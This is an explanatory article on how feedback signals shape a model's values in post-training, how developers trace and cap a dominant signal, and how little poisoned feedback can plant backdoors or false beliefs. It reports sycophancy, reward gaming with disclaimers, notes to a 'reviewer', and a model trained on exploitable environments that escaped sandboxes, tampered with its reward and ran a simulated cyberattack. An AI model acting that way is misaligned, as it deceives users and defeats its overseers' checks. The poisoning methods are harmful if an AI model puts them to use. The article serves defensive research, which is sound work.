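# Limiting how far a single feedback signal can push a model's values during training

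## How feedback changes a model, and where its pull can be limited

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it on far less data to behave the way they want. Much of this later stage, called post-training, uses judgements, such as an annotator picking the better of two answers, a user clicking a thumbs-up, or another model giving a score. Each stream of judgements is a feedback signal, and a commercial model learns from several at once.

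Feedback signals can conflict, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company weighs whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. The weighting shapes the model's behaviour, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o turned out to be sycophantic. Limiting a signal means capping how far it can move the model, whatever judgements it carries. A cap can work even when nobody has noticed that the feedback is bad, but it also holds back good feedback.

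In this work, a model's values are dispositions visible across many prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They gave a model survey questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers (200 questions for Democrats and Republicans) and counted how often it sided with each group. A score of 0.5 means it sided with both equally often. A lean across dozens of questions is much better evidence of a value than one partisan answer, which shows little. The score describes the model's behaviour and doesn't settle whether it has anything that should be called a belief.

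### From one judgement to a score

The usual pipeline took shape in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and training raised the probability of those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts.

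SFT, like every later step, changes the model through gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how steeply the training error (the loss) rises as that parameter grows. In a toy model with two parameters, a gradient of (3, −1) and a step size of 0.01, the update subtracts 0.03 from the first parameter and adds 0.01 to the second. Every training example has its own gradient, and the update follows their average, so one feedback signal can offset another.

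Next come comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each a better and a worse response. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

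Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A to B. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The best-fitting gap is about 0.4 if annotators choose A 60% of the time, and about 3 if they choose it 95% of the time. People who agree therefore produce larger gaps than people who differ, even when both groups are the same size.

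A click applies to one response rather than comparing two, so training uses it slightly differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta, whose chatbot users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Replies with a heart were labelled 1, and those without were labelled 0. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one. They then trained a classifier on this set to estimate the chance that any given reply would receive a heart.

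That estimate became one of three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts either 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger. Users gave hearts to only one message in a thousand, but training on them made the model's tone more bubbly in general. Its helpfulness and safety scores also slipped, and over-optimisation produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The classifier sometimes marked down proper refusals because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them.

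### Reinforcement learning and the reference model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. The update depends less on the raw score than on the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than the average for its prompt.

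Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, finds the advantage by sampling a group of responses to one prompt:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards for that prompt don't push the model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that every token in a response receives that response's advantage, whether or not the token affected the score.

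Leaving out one refinement, GRPO maximises

average over responses and tokens of (ρ × A) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled. The refinement is a clipping rule that removes the incentive to push ρ far from 1. The other symbols concern drift. The policy is π, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually comes from the end of SFT. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy: for each response, take the log of its new probability over its old one, then average these logs using the new probabilities. β sets the price of moving. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and groups of 64 responses.

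A smaller β lets the reward move the model further from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence is proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). Suppose the reference model chooses between two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 1, the resulting policy chooses the better response 73% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.11. With β at 0.5, the figures are 88% and 0.33. Doubling the rewards has exactly the same effect as halving β, so a signal with inflated scores also lets the model move further. The penalty measures only total movement, so it does not separate drift due to hearts from drift due to safety scores.

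### Training directly on the judgements

The reward model is optional. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups together the methods that take gradient steps straight from preference data, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is the original. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward becomes β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Put that into Bradley-Terry and the loss for one pair is

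−log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

DPO's gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by a factor that grows as the policy's ranking of the pair disagrees more with the label. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training. It falls to 0.05 for a pair that the policy ranks as the label does by a margin of 3, and rises to 0.95 for one that it ranks the opposite way by the same margin. This is sensible when the label is right, but if the label is a mistake or a trick, DPO pushes about twenty times harder on the mislabeled pair than on a correctly labeled one the model has already learned.

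Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. Their method, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, takes a single response and a verdict of good or bad. Let r be log(π/π₀) for that response, and let z be an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall, measured as KL divergence. Training then maximises

- w(good) × σ(β(r − z)) for a response somebody liked
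- w(bad) × σ(β(z − r)) for one somebody disliked

The weights w correct for imbalance. With one liked response for every ten disliked, Ethayarajh and colleagues would weight each liked response 10 to 15 times as heavily as each disliked one. The curve flattens at both ends, with a slope of 0.25 in the middle and under 0.02 once β(r − z) reaches 4 in either direction. An example that the current policy fits very poorly therefore has almost no pull. This protects against mislabelled clicks, but the researchers acknowledge that it can also discard examples that are difficult and correct.

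### Volume, scale and coherence

A signal can dominate the average gradient by appearing in enough of the training examples. Liu and colleagues tested this on three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They built training sets in which one group's opinions made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of ten points, and trained the models with five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. On questions the training covered, every sequence exaggerated the imbalance, so a group with a majority of the examples got a larger majority of the answers. On other questions, the models favoured the majority group less strongly, and the effect levelled off once that group's share passed 70%. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the exaggeration disappeared, but they still favoured the majority group.

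The lean was also easier to add than to remove. A second round of SFT on balanced data could restore an even score. DPO on the same data left models close to where they had started, and returning a strongly partisan model to the middle took a clear majority of opposing examples.

The effect of preference training also seems to depend on how much the paired answers differ in values, not only on volume. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked values through post-training and found that SFT sets them, while preference training on widely used datasets hardly changes them. In those datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When the researchers built pairs with a wider gap, preference training overrode the values set by SFT. This is consistent with the results from Liu and colleagues, whose pairs set one group's opinion against another's. A few thousand comparisons about politics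 may therefore change a model's politics more than a million about formatting.

A signal can also dominate training because of its scale. If one grader scores from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, and training simply adds the two, the first grader mostly determines the sum. GRPO's division does not fix this, because it rescales the total after the addition. Gradients can also differ in scale when the rewards show no sign of it. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained models on several tasks with GRPO, sampling each task equally often. The squared gradients for programming were up to 15 times larger than those for one set of maths problems. In a second experiment, those for simple arithmetic were up to 33 times larger than those for harder maths, as if arithmetic's learning rate were 5.7 times higher.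 Yet arithmetic improved the least in the second half of training. These tasks had checkable answers, so the results are not direct evidence about values, but they show that equal sampling does not guarantee equal influence and that a large gradient does not necessarily mean there is a lot left to learn.

Examples also count for more when they all push the same way, a property called coherence. Chatterjee (2020) shows in *Coherent Gradients* that the sum of m gradients of equal length is m times as long as one of them if they point in the same direction, but only about √m times as long if they are unrelated. One hundred examples that agree can therefore match ten thousand unrelated ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a measure of coherence that runs from 0, when the gradients cancel, to 1, when they are identical.

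Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, isolated the effect in small image networks trained with steps about as large as stability allows. When they shifted 50 of 10,000 images in one shared direction, that group dominated the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, and the network learned it faster at the expense of more typical images. The group's influence fell about tenfold when they shifted the images just as far but in random directions.

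There is less evidence for language models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that gradients within each of two fine-tuning datasets often aligned, while gradients from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed. Language models therefore show gradient patterns that could produce this kind of dominance, but the claim that a small, unanimous group of raters could outweigh a large, divided one in this way rests on the arithmetic and the image experiments.

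### Noisy, skewed and poisoned feedback

Noisy feedback is honest but inconsistent. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect mistakes or differences of taste. Errors without a pattern largely cancel, and in Chatterjee's experiments on handwritten digits the network learned correctly labelled images faster than randomly relabelled ones. But this protection fades as the network fits the correct images. When a quarter or half of the labels were scrambled, the mislabelled images then supplied most of the remaining gradient. When three quarters were scrambled, they contributed more to the gradient than the correct ones from the start.

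Skewed feedback is also honest, but the people who give it do not represent those the model is meant to serve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Collecting more feedback from the same people entrenches the skew rather than averaging it out.

Poisoned feedback comes from somebody who wants the trained model to misbehave. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". A poisoner can make every example push the model in the same direction, which honest raters seldom do. But a coordinated campaign can look identical in a dataset to feedback from sincere raters who mostly lean the same way. This is a good reason to prefer limits that don't require judging anyone's motives, at least as a first line of defence.

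### Where a limit can sit

*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT, DPO and GRPO as one equation: an average, over some source of data, of a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of a response's log-probability. Developers can intervene in what enters the average, in the coefficient, or in what they do with the result. The choice has consequences. Before training averages the gradients, an engineer with good records can still tell which user or vendor a push came from. Afterwards only the total is left, and a limit on the total restrains every signal alike. In the order in which a judgement meets them, the possible limits are these:

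1. **The data.** A per-source cap restricts how many examples one user, annotator or incident may contribute.
2. **Group weights.** Developers can count under-represented annotators for more and over-represented ones for less, provided they know who belongs to which group.
3. **The loss and the gradient.** A loss that flattens, as KTO's does, or a ceiling on gradient length stops a single example from pushing too hard.
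4. **The combined reward.** Rescaling the scores, or setting minimum standards for some of them, keeps one reward from swamping the sum.
5. **The single update.** Clipping and trust regions (a trust region is the set of policies near enough to the current one for an update to reach) restrict movement per step. Many small steps can still add up to a long way.
6. **The whole run.** A penalty or budget on KL divergence from the reference model addresses that accumulation.
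7. **Behaviour elsewhere.** A model can stay close to its reference model on average and still change in conditions where nobody rewarded the change, which is known as spillover. Containing it takes training and tests that cover those other conditions.

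## Finding out which signal is moving the model

A limit helps only if it restricts the signal that is changing the model, so developers have to measure each signal's influence before they set a limit. They have to measure again afterwards, because weakening one signal increases the relative influence of the others. If training adds up three rewards and an engineer halves one, the other two make up more of the total, and a quirk that was too faint to notice before may become visible.

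Two incidents at OpenAI show how the search for the responsible signal can differ. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, the company had an obvious possible cause, a new reward, but no test for sycophancy. When its later models began to write about goblins, the mentions were easy to count, but nobody knew what was causing them.

### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

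Changes that are harmless on their own can together reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes favours flattery by 0.4. With one change, the candid reply still wins by 0.6, and with two, it wins by 0.2. With all three, the flattering reply wins by 0.2, a reversal that testing each change separately would not show.

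OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which covered things like maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company compared their ratings and usage. But those ratings included the same kind of clicks that the model had just learned to earn, so the test was poorly suited to exposing the problem. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. Sycophancy wasn't on the list for hands-on testing and had no launch evaluation of its own. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later described this as the wrong call.

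The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed every change at once, so it fixed the product but didn't show which change had caused the problem. OpenAI's account of the thumbs reward is plausible, but the company doesn't describe a training run with only that reward removed. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B test results look good.

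### The goblin audit

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem very alarming. A few months later, the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause.

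The investigators first looked at where the trait was concentrated. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This did not prove that training was responsible, because Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, and such a prompt can produce goblin mentions even if training never rewarded them.

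The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help collect responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the reward signals' scores for responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores for responses containing neither. Comparing responses to the same task matters because tasks differ in how high their scores tend to be and how often they elicit these words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, compared with the roughly half expected if the words had no effect on the score.

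That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the bonus. But a small bonus can be enough, because GRPO rescales scores within each group. Among otherwise tied responses, a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 1. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" or a whimsical style, because responses that mention goblins are probably more whimsical in other ways too. Replacing the goblin with a duller noun and rescoring the text would separate the two effects.

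The team then tracked mentions over the course of training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Removing the prompt does not undo this spillover. OpenAI also found a way the habit could reinforce itself. Rewarded responses contained creatures, some of the model's responses went into later SFT data, and training on them made creatures even more likely. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

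OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 despite never offering the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, ruled out mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant.

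The audit worked as well as it did because a computer can find the word "goblin" without error. Detecting a trait such as deference to authority requires a classifier or a human judge, whose mistakes affect every later step. If the detector and the reward share a bias, the comparison can show no problem when there is one.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Some apparent changes in a model do not come from training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes in the products around the model. The API, which gives developers direct access to the model, was unaffected. Checking whether a behaviour also appears through the API takes much less work than auditing rewards.

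It also helps to confirm what each reward has been scoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought (written reasoning) to the reward function. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. An auditor who relied on the intended design would have wrongly ruled out this influence.

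*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another problem, which Anthropic caught in the middle of a run. In February, the company noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behaviour appeared, which lost three days of training, and changed the tasks responsible. OpenAI's engineers didn't have this option with GPT-5.5 because they found the source of the goblins only after training had begun on data that contained them.

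By spring, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, each a task with its own grader, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of the ones in use for faults such as rewarding cheating. Even when automated monitors correctly warned of a problem, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

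A search for the responsible signal may not find one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, had repeatedly explained away evidence that its targets were real. To see whether a reward had encouraged such biased reasoning, Anthropic measured milder forms of it early, midway and late in the training of five models. If a reward reinforces a habit, the habit should become more common. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of training episodes, and it did not rise noticeably in any of the other models. Anthropic found no single root cause. This evidence is limited because, as the company acknowledges, it is unclear how closely the mild behaviour in training relates to the severe behaviour in the incident.

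### Training again without the suspect

The most direct test is to leave one signal out, train again and compare the two models. Anthropic did something similar before it released Mythos 5. It trained one version on a few environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It trained a second version without those environments and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

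Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake. In a follow-up, it continued training from a checkpoint midway through the original run, using a broader set of these environments. It then scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The shared checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new version about 2.8. The follow-up used a better measure of the trait and a stronger version of the signal, so it does not prove that the original environments would have prevented the incident. It does show that a real effect can look like noise when the evaluation isn't sensitive enough. Branching from a shared checkpoint avoids the need for a full run, but it can't measure the signal's effect before the branch.

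Outsiders can try the same thing with open models. A sensible first step is to find the training stage at which the trait appears. *Where do LLM values come from* ran one values test on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found that both SFT stages made the model safer, while DPO made it less safe. Comparing checkpoints requires no retraining, but it cannot separate the effects of different sources within a stage.

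*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces a harmful behaviour to the models that produced the training responses. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests even when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but after DPO it often complied with them. The DPO data contained 378,000 preference pairs, with responses from 20 language models. The researchers identified the four models whose responses seemed most responsible, removed their data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Harmful responses fell by 84%, and scores on a maths test did not drop.

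Testing every source this way can take many training runs. With 20 sources, there are 20 runs that leave out one, 190 that leave out two, and more than a million possible combinations, not counting repeats to measure noise. The results can also mislead. If two vendors both reward flattery, dropping either one may change little, so neither appears responsible. In the made-up version of the GPT-4o update, removing any one of the three changes restores the candid reply, so each looks like the sole cause. Leaving out a reward is also not enough if its effects have already reached the SFT data, as the goblins did.

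### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example counted for slightly more or less. For a preference pair i, the formula is

influence(i) = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss, and gᵥ is the gradient of the loss on a validation set, a small number of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive result means that giving the pair more weight would increase the validation loss.

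In a model with two parameters, a curvature of 1 in both directions, and gᵥ = (2, 1), a pair with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of −3, so it helps. A pair with gradient (−1, 0) has an influence of +2, so it does harm. If the loss curved four times as sharply along the first parameter, the harmful pair's influence would shrink to 0.5, because the rest of the data would constrain that parameter more tightly. The sum of the influences of all the pairs from one source roughly predicts the result of a leave-one-source-out run. The prediction gets worse for larger sources, because the formula describes tiny changes in a pair's weight, and removing a whole vendor is a much bigger change.

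Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried this on a reward model with eight billion parameters. They took 15,000 pairs from a public dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to wrongly favour the longer response. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response. Influence scores ranked a corrupted pair above a clean one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%.

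Human checkers then reviewed the dataset's original labels for the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. They judged 47 pairs mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they judged 13 mislabelled. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which pairs a person should check first, but too many of the flagged labels were correct to justify deleting pairs automatically.

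The full Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took about a minute and a half. The human effort goes into the validation set, which determines what the method can find. A set of concise answers exposes a bias towards length but wouldn't necessarily expose a political one. As few as 50 examples were enough, provided they resembled the training data. With a validation set from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

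Probes take even less compute. A probe is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Goodfire's researchers built theirs from 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied, by averaging the difference in activations between the two responses. For each training pair, they then measured how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected responses matched this direction. Removing the 30,000 pairs that matched best, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%, but slightly reduced maths performance.

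Once the probe existed, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. The probe also did best overall, although both alternatives beat it when the researchers removed only a few pairs. *Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why such a simple tool works. It shows that probe-based methods are first-order approximations of a type of influence function and perform comparably in less than a tenth of the running time.

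### A ranking that depends on two votes

Influence estimates are most trustworthy when checking them takes little computation. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) checked theirs on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. To find how few votes they would have to drop to change the leader, the researchers used influence scores to pick votes, removed them and recalculated the ranking exactly. On a dataset of 57,477 votes, dropping two was enough to swap the top two models.

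In both of those votes, a user preferred a model ranked below 40th to one of the two leaders. Upsets like these have a large effect on Bradley-Terry scores, just as DPO updates a model most strongly on pairs whose labels contradict the policy's ranking. The top two were also nearly tied, so a small change in their scores could reorder them. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes.

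These are worst cases, so two votes chosen at random are unlikely to matter. A leaderboard also estimates only one score per model, so the result does not mean that two votes could redirect a language model with billions of parameters. The result is relevant to decisions with a narrow margin, such as choosing between two checkpoints by their average human rating. Huang and colleagues ran their check on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer, so there is little reason to skip it. Any fragility the check finds is real, because it recalculates the ranking exactly, but it can miss fragile rankings because the influence scores may pick the wrong votes to drop.

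### When removing the suspects changes nothing

An attribution method can flag examples that look responsible for a behaviour and still mispredict what would happen if they were removed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 SFT examples and picked out seven behaviours that the training seemed to produce, including a liberal lean, a tendency to present both sides, and a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example with probes, other activation-based methods, a gradient-based influence method and a language model judge. Then they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again.

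For most of the behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet the model validated feelings as often as before after the top 10% were removed. Removing all bold type from the data did not reduce the share of answers that used it. Training only on coding problems still produced the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides.

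Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these behaviours in earlier training, as part of a general picture of how an assistant talks, and that almost any assistant data brings them out together. Their experiment was small, using a lightweight form of fine-tuning on 1% of the original dataset, and it covered SFT rather than preference data. But if they are right, some of a model's values have no dominant source, and a per-source cap would not affect them.

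Refusal was the exception, since removing the suspect examples did reduce it. Goodfire's successes also concern refusal. *Predictive data debugging* reports that DPO on two public preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, made models more likely to answer harmful queries. The researchers traced the effect to individual examples, many of which used a fictional setting to excuse an unsafe response. Training on the corrected data improved safety and general performance. So far, the best evidence that developers can find and remove the cause of a trait comes from refusal alone. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, because whether to refuse is a fairly distinct choice that particular examples teach.

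### Looking inside the reward model

All these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has noticed. Another approach is to look inside the reward model to find out what it responds to. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a passage of explicit content.

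To find the features that matter for safety, the researchers used about 102,000 preference pairs from safety datasets and compared each feature's total activity on the preferred responses (h⁺) with its activity on the rejected ones (h⁻):

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average total activity of a feature, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest contrasts for their relevance to safety, and 32 received the top rating. The researchers then gave each pair a higher score the more its preferred response activated the safe features, and the less it activated the unsafe ones, compared with its rejected response.

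To test whether those scores identify the pairs that teach safety, they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring ones and trained new reward models. Flipping just 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, cut the safety score of a model with three billion parameters from 94.9 to 86.9. These are the results for the same model after flipping 5%, with different ways of choosing the pairs:

| Pairs flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
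|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Chosen at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest gap in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen with SAFER | 75.1 | 90.5 |

In the last row, the reward model lost about 20 points on safety while its score on ordinary chat rose slightly. This is one way a reward model's overall accuracy can hide corrupted labels, so relying on general quality checks is risky.

The same ranking can help to clean a dataset. Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score from 94.9 to 96.5, and deleting more did no better. Shi and colleagues used models of only one and three billion parameters and did not train a policy on the resulting rewards, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown. The method also covers only the concept the researchers chose to look for. They selected features for their relevance to safety, so the score would miss a preference for goblins or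 for one political party. An attacker could also use the ranking to poison a dataset, since it shows which labels do the most damage when flipped.

### Planting bad feedback

The surest way to learn what a bad signal looks like is to create one. Min and colleagues did this by flipping labels, as did SAFER. Anthropic did so at a much larger scale by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model tried to break out of simulated sandboxes and tampered with its own reward function. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. These results suggest what Anthropic's checks on training environments may have been preventing.

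To test a limit, developers need at least three training runs. The first uses the planted feedback without the limit, to confirm that the feedback works. The second adds the limit. The third applies the limit to clean data, to measure how much useful learning it blocks. Ideally, the people who set the limit don't know what feedback was planted, since they may otherwise tune the limit to catch little else.

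Planted feedback tends to be easier to filter out than feedback that nobody planted. Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture produced a model that gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge rated most suspicious reduced this to zero. Using a probe to choose the examples reduced it to 2.7%, and choosing them at random reduced it to 13.9%. The same kinds of tools then failed on six of the seven behaviours that nobody had planted. In the mixture, half of the data came from one bad source on one subject, and the judge could recognise it on sight. A harder test would plant far fewer examples, spread them over many accounts and topics, and make each one look reasonable when read alone.

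## How much poisoned feedback it takes to change a model

Since 2023, security researchers have been adding small amounts of bad feedback to training data to see how little it takes to make a model misbehave. Most of them try to create a backdoor, where the model acts normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. They usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

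### The early attacks

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned preference pairs so that a trigger made the trained model comply with harmful requests. RankPoison, from the same year, changed only which answer was labeled better. Best-of-Venom (2024) added new pairs, and PoisonBench (2024) provided a common set of attacks for comparing models. According to *GREAT* (2025), poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough in work of this kind. In 2024, Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning just 0.5% of the data, while attacks on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, had needed at least 4%.

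All these attackers could write or relabel training data, which a dishonest vendor can do but a chatbot user can't. The studies also mostly reported the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, which suggests that a large enough dataset would dilute any attack. Later experiments cast doubt on whether attackers need that level of access and whether a larger dataset protects the model.

### An attack with only prompts and clicks

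In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has no more access than any chatbot user. The attacker can only choose prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the model's answers. The attacker uses prompts that make the model about equally likely to give an accurate answer or a false one, then upvotes the false answers.

Such prompts produced the false answer in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 68% with Zephyr 7B. The researchers then built a training set to imitate the resulting logs, with 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones from a public preference dataset, and trained Zephyr on it using KTO.

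Each test question offered the model one accurate answer and one false one. Before training, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time with the simplest version of the attack and 65% with the strongest. Guessing would give 50%, so the simplest version left the model no better than chance at picking the accurate answer, and only the strongest made it favour the false one.

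The attack worked better with fake financial news, which the model chose 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose it 73% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

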